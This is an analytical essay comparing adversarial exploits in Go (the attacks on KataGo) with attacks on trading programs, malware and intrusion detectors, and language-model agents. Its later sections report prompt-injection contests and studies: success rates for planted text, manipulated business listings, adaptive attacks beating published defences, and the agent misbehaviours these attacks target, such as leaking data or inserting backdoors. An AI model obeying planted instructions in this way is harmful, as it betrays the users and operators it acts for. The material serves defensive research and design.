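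The adversary got round this partly by learning from more than the result of each game. It inherited KataGo's design, which includes several extra outputs that play no part in choosing moves. One predicts the opponent's next move, and another predicts which player will own each point of the board at the end. Training penalises errors in these predictions with terms called auxiliary losses. Even a lost game therefore supplies an owner for each of the 361 points and a reply to predict after every move, so the network can learn a good deal about Go and about KataGo before it wins a game.

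The adversary also trained on a curriculum of gradually stronger opponents, with 28 stages for the cyclic attack. This meant that for much of its training it faced an opponent it sometimes beat, and it could learn from its wins and losses. With noisy payoffs, even deciding when to move to the next stage would take many trials.

The trading trick above has about a tenth of the signal, relative to noise, of a 60% win rate in Go, so confirming it takes about 100 times as many trials. As a rough estimate, if discovery scaled the same way, the adversary's million games would become 100 million trades, too many to make unnoticed in a live market. Discovery may not scale by exactly this factor, though, because a learner can use auxiliary signals in a market too. For example, an attacker can learn how a program changes its quotes after a purchase without waiting for a profit.

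Finding an exploit also means trying many ideas that don't work, and some of those will look good. At a 5% false-alarm rate, 100 worthless tricks produce about five apparent successes. In finance, the deflated Sharpe ratio adjusts for this by comparing a strategy with the best result that luck would be expected to produce from the same number of attempts. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) had logged 545 trials by the time it evaluated its main strategies on 139 days of data. For one of those strategies, it calculated that the best of 545 attempts without skill would be expected to reach a Sharpe ratio of 0.26 per day, or about 4 per year, far more than most real funds achieve.

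The amount of data needed grows slowly with the number of attempts. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) quotes an approximation for the minimum length of a test, $2 \ln N / E^2$, where $N$ is the number of attempts and $E$ is the upper limit on the Sharpe ratio expected from the luckiest worthless attempt. With a yearly ratio of 1, the minimum is about nine years for 100 attempts and about eighteen for 10,000. An attacker with plenty of computing power can make the extra attempts but may not have the extra nine years of data.

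Gencay ran this kind of search with language models. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 put together 100 trading strategies and tested them on US share prices from 2017 to 2021. The best had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69, compared with 1.15 for holding the shares. After Gencay adjusted for the number of attempts, this strategy fell short of the usual 95% standard, and its Sharpe ratio dropped to 0.18 on data from 2022 to 2025. A search with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 also produced no strategy that met the standard. In a separate nine-year test on a range of funds, a portfolio with random weights gained 23%.

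Neither model was designed to make a particular opponent fail, and large US companies are about the hardest place to find an ordinary edge, so the searches are weak evidence of how many weaknesses trading programs have. They do show how easily a computer search produces something that looks like an exploit. An attacker who bets on the best of 100 backtests will often lose money to other traders.

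By Gencay's arithmetic, someone who tests a single idea chosen in advance needs less evidence, because they aren't picking the luckiest of many attempts. Pelrine already knew what he was going to do when he tried the cyclic attack on an unfamiliar KataGo bot. He won 14 of 15 games, which an evenly matched player would do about once in 2,000 tries. Someone who knows how a trading program sets its prices, or who used to work at the firm that built it, is in a similar position. The hardest part of their work is already done, and they need only enough trades to confirm what they suspect.

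### Systems that answer with little noise

The figure of 15,500 trades depends on the numbers chosen, and an attacker can often choose better ones. Noise grows roughly with the square root of time. A share whose price typically moves 2% in a trading day moves about 0.5% in 24 minutes, but only about 0.04% in ten seconds. If the attacker can earn the same 0.01% by holding the share for ten seconds, the formula gives about 110 trades. The true number would be higher, because the gap between buying and selling prices matters more over such short periods. An exploit that pays within seconds is therefore far easier to find than a forecast of next month's prices.

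Attackers can get even clearer feedback from market makers, the traders that continuously offer to buy and to sell. Suppose a market maker's program raises its quotes by a fixed step after every purchase, however small. An attacker can buy a few shares and see the quotes move, regardless of what the share is really worth or does in the next hour. After a handful of purchases, the attacker knows the rule and can raise the quotes with small purchases, then sell a large amount at the higher price. Two Norwegian day traders did roughly this to a program run by the US firm Timber Hill.

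On a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly, some attackers can learn the payoff before they act. Anyone can usually copy the programs that run on the ledger, including automated exchanges. An attacker can privately copy the ledger's current state, run a transaction on the copy and see the exact profit. Someone else's transaction could still go through first and change the state, but attackers can often write theirs to cancel itself if the profit has gone, which limits the loss to a fee.

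In cybersecurity an attempt often either works or fails, as when a password opens an account or doesn't, so one success is enough to show that an exploit works, without any averaging. But successes may be rare. If each attempt works with probability $p$, an attacker needs about $3/p$ attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. Franco's automated attacks on Anthropic's Fable 5 succeeded 2.72% of the time, which would mean about 110 attempts if they were all independent and equally likely to work. In reality some requests are much easier than others, so the number of attempts needed varies a lot from one request to another.

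Like the Go adversary when it started, a network intruder gets clear results, but nearly all of them are failures. The intruder too can look for auxiliary signals. A login page that gives one error for an unknown username and another for a wrong password lets an attacker find valid usernames without getting in. Operators can remove that signal by showing the same message for both. They can also record a suspicious login silently instead of blocking it, so the attacker doesn't learn which attempts raised an alarm.

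A trading firm could try something similar by adding randomness to its program's quotes. Doubling the noise in what the attacker sees quadruples the trials needed, but ordinary customers get worse quotes. The average mistake remains, so an attacker who runs enough trials can still find it.

Randomness is also a poor defence against an attacker who has a private copy of the program. The attacker can run the copy twice on the same stretch of market data, once with an extra order and once without, and compare the results. Most of the noise is common to both runs and cancels. If the payoffs of the two runs have a correlation $\rho$, the variance of their difference is $2(1-\rho)$ times the variance of one run. At a correlation of 0.99 that is a fiftieth, so the attacker needs about 310 pairs of runs instead of the 15,500 trades. Recorded prices can't react to the extra order as live traders would,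 so the attacker would still want to confirm the result in the market, but the long search would already have taken place in private, much as it did in Go.

### What the victim can see

In *Noise* (Black, 1986), the economist Fischer Black thought that noise left everyone in a market partly uninformed. He divided traders into those who act on information and those who act on noise because they mistake it for information. Noise traders lose money as a group, which makes it worthwhile for informed traders to trade. But informed traders can never be sure that they aren't trading on noise themselves, so they limit how much they risk. Black concluded that it would be hard to show that informed traders have an edge, and equally hard to show that noise traders are losing. He admitted that he couldn't think of a conventional test that would separate his views from other people's. The difficulty of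 showing that noise traders are losing, at least, follows from the sample-size formula.

A trading desk that would otherwise break even on average might lose \$100,000 a day to an exploit, while its daily results vary for unrelated reasons with a standard deviation of \$1 million. Because the standard deviation is ten times the mean loss, the formula gives about 620 trading days, or two and a half years, before the desk could expect to detect the loss from its results alone. By then it would have lost about \$62 million. If the desk didn't know what it would normally earn, it would have to compare results from before and after the exploit began, and would need about 1,240 days of each.

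Even if every dollar the attacker wins is a dollar the desk loses, the attacker can know much sooner, because the desk's results include every position it holds, while the attacker can isolate the trades that belong to the attack. If the attacker makes the same \$100,000 a day with daily swings of \$200,000, 25 days are enough.

Clear payoffs, like those in Go, make an exploit quick to find and to notice. Anyone who watched KataGo lose 97% of its games to a beginner-level program would know within an afternoon that something was wrong, even though KataGo's own estimate of its chance of winning stayed high until late in each game. In a noisy market, an exploit that takes a small amount each day could go unnoticed for years.

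Instead of relying on its total, the desk can sort its trades by customer and check whether prices tend to move against it after it deals with one of them. If it isolates the attacker's trades, it faces the same \$200,000 swings and could spot the loss in the same 25 days. But it doesn't know which customer to suspect, which brings back the problem of the lucky attempt. With 500 innocent customers and a 5% false-alarm rate, about 25 would look suspicious by chance. With a stricter threshold that keeps the chance of accusing anyone wrongly to about 5%, the desk needs about 83 days. That is far fewer than 620 but still more than three times what the attacker needs, and on an anonymous exchange the desk may not be able to sort its trades by customer.

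## Action spaces without a fixed list of moves

An agent's action space is everything it can do at a given moment. A Go adversary has at most 362 options on each turn, all listed by the rules, but no such list exists for a trader or a network intruder. A trader trying to profit from a rival's trading program can vary the price, size and timing of orders, split them across exchanges, or publish a rumour that the program will read. An intruder who can't get past a company's login page can write to one of its employees. An open action space makes some attacks much harder to search for, but it also gives attackers ways to reach a victim that no Go player has.

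### Searching without a list

The attack on KataGo depended on a fixed list of moves, because the adversary learned by shifting its choices among the 362 moves towards those that won. The rules of Go also determine what the board looks like after each move, so the adversary's search only had to predict KataGo's replies.

A trader placing a single order on a stock exchange has more options than a player taking a turn in Go. With a choice of buying or selling, 100 prices and 1,000 sizes, there are 200,000 possible orders, and the trader can send one at any moment. An attacker could limit the search to ten prices and ten sizes, which leaves 200 orders. But choosing that shorter list means guessing where the weakness is, and the search will never find an exploit that needs a size the list leaves out.

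Looking ahead is also harder, because to train an adversary in private, the attacker needs a program that computes what happens after each action. Attackers can copy the state of a blockchain exactly, but they can't copy a stock exchange together with all its traders, or a company network they have never seen. If the simulator is only approximate, the adversary will learn to exploit errors in the simulator as readily as errors in the victim, so its best attack may fail against the real target.

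### Attacks that have to work outside the model

An attacker in Go also directly controls part of the model's input, which attackers in security often cannot do. KataGo's network receives the positions of the stones, and the adversary places some of them. A malware detector usually receives a summary of a program, which an attacker can change only by changing the program.

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, worked out what this means for attackers. They call the world of real objects, such as apps, the problem space, and the lists of numbers that a classifier receives the feature space. A function $\varphi$ turns an object $z$ into its features $x = \varphi(z)$. On paper, an attacker can look for a change $\delta$ that makes the classifier label $x + \delta$ as harmless. But there is usually no way to turn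 $x + \delta$ back into a working app. The attacker has to edit the app itself, and after a series of edits $T$ its features are

$$\varphi(T(z)) = x + \delta + \eta$$

Here $\eta$ stands for side-effect features, which change only because the app must still work. Adding a function call, for instance, may require adding the libraries it depends on.

Pierazzi and colleagues set four conditions for a real attack. The attacker must be able to make the edits (available transformations). The edited object must still do its job, so malware must still do harm (preserved semantics). It must also look normal to a person who inspects it (plausibility). The attack must survive routine processing, such as a tool that strips out unused code (robustness to preprocessing). They prove that an attack on the features is necessary for a real attack but not sufficient. An attack on the features is sure to carry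 over if the attacker can set every feature to any value, as with the pixels of a digital picture.

Trading also has side effects. Suppose a program buys whenever prices rise on heavy volume. To create that pattern, an attacker has to buy shares, which may lose value before the attacker can sell them. A calculation based only on the program's inputs would leave out this risk.

In the team's own experiment, the four conditions made attacks more laborious but didn't prevent them. The researchers gathered about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018, roughly a tenth of them malware. They trained a detector called DREBIN, which checks whether an app contains particular permissions, web addresses and other components, and a second version hardened against evasion. Their software then transplanted code from harmless apps into malware, placing it so that it never ran.

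Every altered app that the software managed to build got past both the ordinary detector and the hardened one. Most took under 100 seconds to make, and none took more than about 33 minutes. The result excludes apps on which the code-editing tool crashed, and it assumes the attacker knows the detector's training data and weights, which few criminals would. Hardening the detector forced the attack to change more features, which looks like protection, but the finished apps had much the same overall statistics as those that beat the ordinary detector.

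Network traffic gives an attacker less room. An intruder who wants to copy 10 megabytes out of a company has to send 10 megabytes, which takes 20,000 packets of 500 bytes or 10,000 packets of 1,000 bytes. An attack calculated on features such as packet size and packet count might call for packets that are both small and few, which couldn't carry that much data. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) gives such links between features as one reason why calculated attacks are impractical against network intrusion detectors, the programs that watch traffic for signs of a break-in. It adds that outsiders can't see inside these detectors and that operators don't let outsiders query them. These constraints are real, though they also support the paper's own proposal to do without expensive special defences.

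### What attackers do instead

The lack of a fixed list of moves is a problem for defenders too. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why researchers had built so many intrusion detectors based on machine learning while network operators used so few. They argued that machine learning is good at recognising things similar to what it has seen before, as a spam filter does. This suits a closed world, where the training examples cover everything that can turn up. But to catch a new kind of attack, a detector must recognise something missing from its training data. Normal traffic also varies so much that most of what looks new is harmless.

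On a network with a million connections a day, an intrusion detector that wrongly flags one in a thousand produces 1,000 false alarms a day, and someone has to check them. Operators can raise the detector's threshold to reduce false alarms, but this makes it easier for real intruders to go undetected.

Sommer and Paxson were less worried about attackers who would study a detector's model to evade it, because that takes effort and expertise, and most attackers weren't after a particular victim and could move on to an easier one. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), by Giovanni Apruzzese, Hyrum Anderson and colleagues, supports this view. Many academic attacks rely on gradients, which show how to change an input so that a model's output moves in a chosen direction. The 2022 paper examined three cases from practice and concluded that real attackers get past machine-learning systems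 with simple tactics. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues couldn't identify anyone who had computed gradients for a real-world attack.

Later papers mostly accept this finding but disagree about what it implies. *A No-Defense Defense* repeats it and argues that the most practical attacks on intrusion detectors are small, blind changes to traffic that require no knowledge of the model. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker without gradients could make random changes and keep the ones that help.

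The finding is weaker evidence against a Go-style attack than it seems. The Go team didn't compute KataGo's gradients either, because they had ruled out using its weights. But they had a copy they could play a million games against, and an outsider facing a company's intrusion detector has no such copy.

The more serious objection is that attackers may not need to fool the model. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) observed that specially designed inputs are only one way to attack deployed systems. A Go player can beat KataGo only through moves on the board, but an intruder can buy a stolen password. If the password is cheaper than training an adversary, a flaw in the detector may go unused for years.

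### Agents that read text

Language-model agents read emails, web pages and product listings, and strangers write some of these. An attacker can therefore use prompt injection, which means placing text where an agent will read it and take it as an instruction. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are $10^{400}$ possible sequences of 100 words, compared with about $10^{170}$ decision points in Go. But attackers don't have to try them all, because they know the language and have some idea of what persuades a reader.

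*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated market, built mainly at Microsoft, where language models did all the buying and selling. The agents, which acted for customers, restaurants or building contractors, had only five actions: search, send a text message, propose an order, pay, and collect incoming messages. Each customer wanted particular items and amenities and gained nothing from an order that lacked any of them. The gain from a complete order was twice the average price of its items, minus the price paid. When every seller was honest and the search function returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total gain for customers.

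The team then gave some businesses manipulative descriptions, which customers' agents would see when searching. Some descriptions listed made-up awards, some made false claims of popularity, and some tried to frighten buyers away from competitors. Others contained a prompt injection, in a basic or a stronger version. The researchers measured the average number of payments the manipulating business received, out of a possible 3.

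Claude Sonnet 4.5 was virtually unaffected by any of these tactics. For GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the mean was typically below 1, although Gemini's was 1.6 in the restaurant market under the stronger injection. GPT-4o and two smaller open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, did much worse, and injections often diverted all their payments to the manipulator. The two smaller models also paid more to businesses with fake credentials or popularity.

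The models differ enough to matter to anyone choosing a shopping agent. The good results are less reassuring than they seem, because the researchers wrote the manipulative texts in advance and did not revise the ones that failed.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a public contest that the security company Gray Swan AI held in March and April 2025, with sponsors including the UK AI Security Institute. Almost 2,000 people competed for \$171,800 in prizes by trying to make agents, running on 22 different models, break their rules in 44 simulated workplaces. They could revise their attacks as often as they liked. Of about 1.8 million attempts, more than 62,000 succeeded, or roughly one in 29. Every model failed on every kind of forbidden behaviour the organisers targeted.

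Zou and colleagues also give success rates per session with a model, which are higher than the rate per attempt. They separate attacks in which the participant talked to the agent from indirect ones, which planted text in something the agent would read:

| Type of violation | Direct conversation | Planted text |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Pursuing a forbidden objective | 7.0% | – |
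| Producing prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Taking a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All types | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Planted text worked nearly five times as often overall, and almost nine times as often when the aim was to cause a prohibited action. Go has no equivalent, because a player cannot give the opponent instructions by placing stones.

Attacks were also easy to reuse. The team selected 4,700 successful ones and ran them against 19 models, including some that hadn't been in the contest. One try produced 20% to 60% of the forbidden behaviours, depending on the model, and ten tries produced nearly all of them for most models. Finding the attacks was the hard part, and someone had already done it, much as Pelrine could learn the cyclic attack from the adversary's games.

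*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder follow-up contest. Participants could only plant text, and in nearly all scenarios the agent's final reply also had to show the user no sign of a problem. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the $3/p$ rule, an attacker would need about 600 attempts against Opus 4.5 for a 95% chance of at least one success, and about 35 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the contest, so participants don't seem to have been running out of ideas.

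Unlike most real attackers, the participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to make the agent take. Dziemian and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn. Even so, 600 tries is far fewer than the cyclic adversary's million games. For agents that read text from strangers, the open action space has made attacks easier to find.

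### Legal moves under incomplete rules

The pass attack on KataGo used only legal moves and won under the scoring rule in a position that two human players would have counted as a win for KataGo. The Go players who objected to it appealed to the rule's purpose, which is to replace the agreement two players reach about which stones are dead.

In Go, the rules give a result for every possible position, so they can settle whether an exploit is allowed. Markets and networks have several sets of rules that don't match. An exchange's software accepts some orders that the exchange's own rulebook forbids, and the law may forbid others. A web server may send a private file to anyone who types the right address, though the owner would call that a leak. An attacker can therefore do something that the software allows but every other set of rules forbids. Nobody has written rules for some actions because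 nobody thought of them.

*Magentic Marketplace* contains a milder example. Every model that Bansal and colleagues tested strongly favoured the first proposal it received. First offers won 60% to 100% of the time, and for most models third offers almost never won. This gave sellers who replied quickly a 10- to 30-fold advantage. A business could profit by instantly sending a mediocre offer, without lying or breaking any rules. Most people would call the fast reply good service, but the customer would get a worse deal than an agent that compared offers could have found.

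An adversary trained only to win doesn't distinguish between gaps in the rules and gaps in the victim's skill. The adversary that learned the pass attack was rewarded for winning and found a way to win through the scoring rule. In a setting with incomplete rules, the same kind of search would turn up both kinds of gap, so an attacker would have more to find.

### Shrinking the action space

Designers can restrict an open action space by giving an agent a spending limit, a list of approved actions or a fixed format for messages.

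The patch against the pass attack was a restriction of this sort, because it took away KataGo's ability to pass early. It stopped the attack completely, with little loss of strength. Wang and colleagues found that the patched program won 456 of 1,000 games against the unpatched one when neither used search, and 461 of 1,000 when both used 2,048 visits. They call the two about equally strong, but an equal program would do that badly over the 2,000 games only about once in 10,000 times, so there was probably a small loss. The next adversary then beat the patched program with the cyclic attack. The patch couldn't prevent this because the attack needs only a sequence of ordinary moves, which KataGo's designers had to allow.

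Restrictions can still greatly improve the security of agents that currently rely on instructions. Zou and colleagues describe a medical assistant that was told never to open another patient's record, but whose look-up function accepted any patient's number. In another scenario, an agent sold insulin under a legal maximum of \$35 a vial, and participants had to get it to charge \$350. If the look-up function had worked only for the current patient, and the sales system had rejected any price above \$35, participants could not have caused either violation by persuading the agent. The contest's success rates therefore overstate the danger to a company that builds such limits into its software, though they are a reasonable indication of the danger to one that only writes them into the agent's instructions.

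A spending limit reduces what an attack can earn. If an agent can pay at most $c$ without approval, an attack works with probability $p$, and each attempt costs the attacker $k$, the expected profit per attempt is at most

$$pc - k$$

With the 0.5% success rate of Claude Opus 4.5 and a \$50 limit, an attacker's expected gain per attempt is 25 cents minus the cost of the attempt. That may still be profitable for someone who can send the same email to a million agents, whereas a \$1 limit would reduce the 25 cents to half a cent. A limit on total daily spending gives the owner of a single agent a firmer benefit. However many flaws the agent has, its payments can't lose more than that amount in a day. This worst-case guarantee doesn't require anyone to find the flaws.

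The limit covers only payments, but agents can do harm in other ways. An allow-list covers more, because it names the actions an agent may take and blocks the rest. Dziemian and colleagues tested attacks that such a list would miss, using harmful actions close to the agent's normal work. An agent sorting email might mark a message about a contract deadline as read, so that its user missed the deadline. A coding agent might add a backdoor while fixing a bug. An allow-list can't forbid marking emails as read or editing code when that is the agent's job. Dziemian and colleagues recommend designs that also keep outsiders' text away from the part of the system that decides what to do next.

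Defenders can also make the attacker's actions useless without blocking them. The Android attack only added code to malware, so it would fail against a detector in which adding features can only raise the suspicion score. Pierazzi and colleagues note that when other researchers built such a detector for Windows malware, it produced many false alarms and its detection rate fell by 13% on average.

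Combining several defences seems to help. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports on a ten-day contest in which 217 people attacked AI systems. About 98% completed the introductory task, while about 34% still solved the final one, which had multi-step defences. Some people may have given up, so the drop may exaggerate how well the defences worked.

Deciding whether to fix the format of messages is harder. *Magentic Marketplace* already limited its agents to five actions, and the manipulation came through the free text of the business descriptions. A designer could replace that text with fields for price, opening hours and parking. But one reason to have agents talk to each other is to discuss details that no form has a field for.

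Limits on choice can help the customer's agent too. When Bansal and colleagues had the search function return 100 businesses instead of three, total customer welfare fell by about 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4. A shorter list would avoid much of that loss. But it would also make a place on the list more valuable, which would give dishonest sellers a reason to attack the ranking instead.

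Stock exchanges accept orders in a strict format, with little more than a direction, a price and a quantity, which leaves no room for a prompt injection. But because the format defines every valid order, a computer can search through the possible orders as the Go adversary searched through its moves, although there are far more orders than moves. The day traders who beat Timber Hill's program did so using only valid orders in the right sequence.

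## Opponents and conditions that change

The cyclic adversary trained against frozen copies of KataGo, which did not learn from their losses. Opponents in markets and cybersecurity retrain their models, change their settings or stop trading. Markets and networks also change over time, so an exploit that once worked may stop working.

An update can end an exploit before the gains justify the effort of finding it. But KataGo's history suggests that most updates leave a weakness in place unless developers know what they are trying to fix.

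### Why a fixed victim is easier to attack

Wang and colleagues assumed that the victim is fixed, so the attacker can combine evidence from all its past games to predict how the victim will play next. If the victim changes halfway through, some of that evidence comes from a different opponent.

The trading trick in the earlier example, with an edge of 0.01% and a standard deviation of 0.5%, took about 15,500 trades to confirm. At 1,000 trades a day, that is about three weeks. If the target's owner retrains the program every weekend, the attacker gets only 5,000 trades against each version. By the same formula, 5,000 trades can reliably reveal only an edge of about 0.018% or more:

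$$\frac{(1.645 + 0.842) \times 0.5\%}{\sqrt{5{,}000}} \approx 0.018\%$$

Weekly retraining would therefore hide the smaller flaws if each new version had different ones. If the same flaw survives from week to week, the attacker can combine several weeks of data to find it.

A victim that learns isn't always a harder target. Suppose it keeps a memory $h$ of what has happened and updates it by a rule $u$:

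$$a_\nu \sim \pi_\nu(\cdot \mid s, h), \qquad h' = u(h, s, a_\alpha, a_\nu)$$

Here $s$ is the current state, and $a_\alpha$ and $a_\nu$ are the adversary's and the victim's actions. If the rule never changes, the attacker still has a one-player problem, because the victim's memory is part of the environment and the attacker can influence it. The Timber Hill program that two Norwegian day traders beat had a fixed rule of this kind and always adjusted its prices in the same way. An attacker has more trouble with changes it can't predict, such as retraining on other people's data or an engineer stepping in.

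### What happened when KataGo changed

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began adding the ring positions to its training. This was a form of adversarial training, which means training a system on the inputs that attackers use against it. The original adversary's win rate then fell steadily. It won none of 50 games against a network released in May 2023, with KataGo using 32 visits. Fifty games can't rule out a true win rate of a few per cent, but the attack was no longer reliable.

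Wang and colleagues then continued training the adversary against the newer networks, using another 1,155 days of computing on a V100 processor. The adversary won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000 visits. It still won by capturing rings, though it set them up slightly differently.

The extra training took about half as much computing time as the original 2,223 days and produced a weaker attack than the original, which had won 97% of games at 4,096 visits against the undefended KataGo. Each additional point of win rate also took more computing than before. Wang and colleagues think it plausible that, with much more adversarial training, exploiting KataGo could require too much computing to be practical.

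*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* reports that another retrained adversary won 65% of games at 4,096 visits against a KataGo network from the end of 2023. In February 2024, the developer added positions from the paper's new attacks to KataGo's training data. After further retraining, an adversary beat the May 2024 network in 56% of games at 65,536 visits.

They also ran their own arms race, starting from the 2022 KataGo and the original cyclic adversary. In each of nine rounds, they trained the victim against a frozen copy of the latest adversary until the victim's win rate levelled off. Then they froze the victim and trained the adversary against it until the adversary won most games or used up its training budget. With 256 visits, each victim quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the adversary it was training on. It also beat the adversaries from earlier rounds. But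 the ninth adversary, trained against the finished victim, still won 42% of games when that victim used 65,536 visits.

This adversary had used 26% as much computing as the victim, whose total includes the long self-play training that first made it strong. Within the nine rounds alone, the attack used much more computing than the defense.

| Victim | Attacker | Victim's visits | Attacker's win rate |
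|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original cyclic adversary | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Original cyclic adversary | 32 | 0% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained adversary | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, end of 2023 | Retrained adversary | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained adversary | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ninth adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
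| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained adversary | 65,536 | 78% |

The ninth adversary had an advantage because it had developed alongside the victims. To test more fairly what an outsider could do, the team trained another adversary without access to the victim's intermediate versions. It started from an early version of the cyclic adversary that had not yet learned to use rings, but it learned a ring attack anyway. After 500 days of computing, it was winning more than 60% of games at 256 visits, which was faster progress than the original adversary had made against an undefended KataGo. At 4,096 visits, its win rate stalled at 4%. The nine rounds therefore protected the victim, but only when it searched a lot and faced an attacker that had not developed alongside it.

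All nine adversaries in the series used rings, which differed in size, position and the stones inside them. These differences mattered little to a human defender, but the victims had to learn almost every variation separately. Even after thousands of examples of one ring, they could fail to learn the general rule that an amateur player picks up easily.

These results suggest that a fixed attack is easy to defend against, and the repair team think that a large enough collection of attacks might one day make a Go program fully robust. But stopping one attack is weak evidence that a defence will stop an adaptive attack, which the attacker redesigns after studying the defence.

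The team also suggest updating the victim while the attacker is still learning, so the attacker never has a fixed target. This could work for a service that receives all its users' queries, but not for a program that people can download and attack in private.

### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

KataGo continues to release new networks. Its public training site lists a strong one in March 2026 and a larger, very strong one in April. By July, volunteers had contributed about 95 million training games, and the project had uploaded 944 networks since the training run began in November 2020, or roughly one every two days.

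Few trading firms replace their models as often as KataGo's developers did, but the frequent changes alone did not remove KataGo's weakness in ring positions. That weakness lasted through most of its training up to 2022, and attacks on it began to fail only after the developers deliberately added ring positions to the training.

The site's strength ratings come from games between KataGo networks, so a rising rating shows that new networks beat old ones. It is little evidence of how well they would play against an opponent as odd as the cyclic adversary.

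KataGo also changed its design in 2026, releasing a network based on transformers, according to *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, an announcement by AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis. AI Sensei found the new network significantly stronger at the same speed. The repair team's own transformer was vulnerable to a retrained adversary. The team also mentions another group's network that mixed the old and new designs, which resisted ring positions better but was still vulnerable. The 2026 transformer was trained differently, so neither result shows how it would do. The two Go teams have published no attacks on networks newer than the May 2024 one, so it is not known whether a retrained adversary would beat the current ones.

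The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo 2–1 in a three-game series in July 2026, with a two-stone handicap in his favor. Many experts had thought that even one win would be a success. Shin's win is weak evidence of a hidden flaw in KataGo, because the handicap was substantial and he played calmly for territory in the deciding game instead of setting a trap. He said he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently on the same terms.

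The match does show one advantage of playing against a program. Shin spent months studying KataGo beforehand. KataGo learns from games against itself, so it had no comparable way to prepare for him.

### Defences against attackers who adapt

Language models show the same gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules. For most of these defences, the inventors had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, using reinforcement learning, automated search, gradients and human testers, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

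The original reports may have been careful, since a defence can stop every attack in a standard collection and still fail against someone who knows how it works. The new figures have limits too, because they describe determined attackers with plenty of computing power and many attempts. A defence that fails 90% of the time against such attackers might still make an attack too expensive for a petty thief.

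A developer can try to find adaptive attacks before outsiders do. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a form of self-play in which one language model learns to attack while another learns to resist. The attacker plants its text partway through the defender's task and gets no reward if the attack is invalid. Resistance to prompt injection rose almost continuously on tests not used in training.

The attackers often settled on a narrow class of attacks, but training against several defenders at once made the attacks more varied. In the Go arms race, nine successive adversaries kept finding new kinds of ring, and the repair team names a lack of variety in training as one of two main obstacles. A defender can become very good at resisting its training partner's attacks and still be vulnerable to a different attacker's. Rising scores are encouraging, but training a new attacker against the finished model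 is a harder test.

### Whether an exploit lasts long enough to pay

An attacker looking for profit can tolerate an exploit that will eventually stop working, as long as it lasts long enough. Ignoring penalties, the condition is simple:

$$\text{profit} = (\text{daily gain} \times \text{days the exploit survives}) - \text{cost of finding it}$$

Suppose an exploit costs \$300,000 to find and earns \$10,000 a day, so it breaks even after 30 days. The attacker loses \$200,000 if the victim's owner fixes the flaw after 10 days, but gains \$600,000 if the flaw lasts 90 days. The same exploit can therefore lose or make money depending on how quickly the victim changes.

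The attacker has to spend the \$300,000 without knowing how long the exploit will last. If the owner has a 5% chance each day of fixing the flaw, the exploit will last about 20 days on average, and the attacker should expect to lose \$100,000. About one such exploit in five would last more than 30 days and make money. A few well-publicised successes could therefore make this kind of attack look more profitable than it is.

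After a repair, the attacker can look for a new version of the exploit, which may cost less than the first. Against KataGo, retraining took about half as much computing as the original attack. At that ratio, a new version would cost \$150,000 and break even in 15 days if it earned as much per day as the original. But the attacker earns nothing during the search, and the retraining against KataGo would have taken about 12 days with 100 processors. If the owner repaired the flaw every 30 days, the attacker would have 18 days to earn \$180,000, for a profit of only \$30,000 per round.

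A renewed exploit may also earn less. Suppose a bettor stakes \$1 on the adversary in each game against KataGo, and the winner takes both stakes. If the adversary wins with probability $p$, the bettor's average profit is $2p - 1$ dollars per game. At 4,096 visits, betting on the original adversary would have made about 95 cents per game. Betting on the retrained one, which won 47% of its games, would have lost 6 cents per game.

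Losing 47% of games is still a terrible result for KataGo, because a beginner-level program should almost never beat it. Someone who got favourable odds because of KataGo's reputation would make money betting against it. At even stakes, though, the partial repair would have made that bet unprofitable. A defender worried about theft may therefore need much less robustness than the Go researchers were looking for.

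### How long exploits last outside games

In markets, an exploit can fade because other people find it. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, studied 97 characteristics that academic papers had found to predict share returns. Compared with the period each original paper had studied, returns were 26% lower between the end of that period and publication, and 58% lower after publication.

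The first drop gives an upper limit on how much of the original result was luck, because few outsiders knew about the signals yet. McLean and Pontiff attribute the remaining 32 percentage points to investors who read the research and traded on it. The signals still kept some value, perhaps because trading on them is costly or risky.

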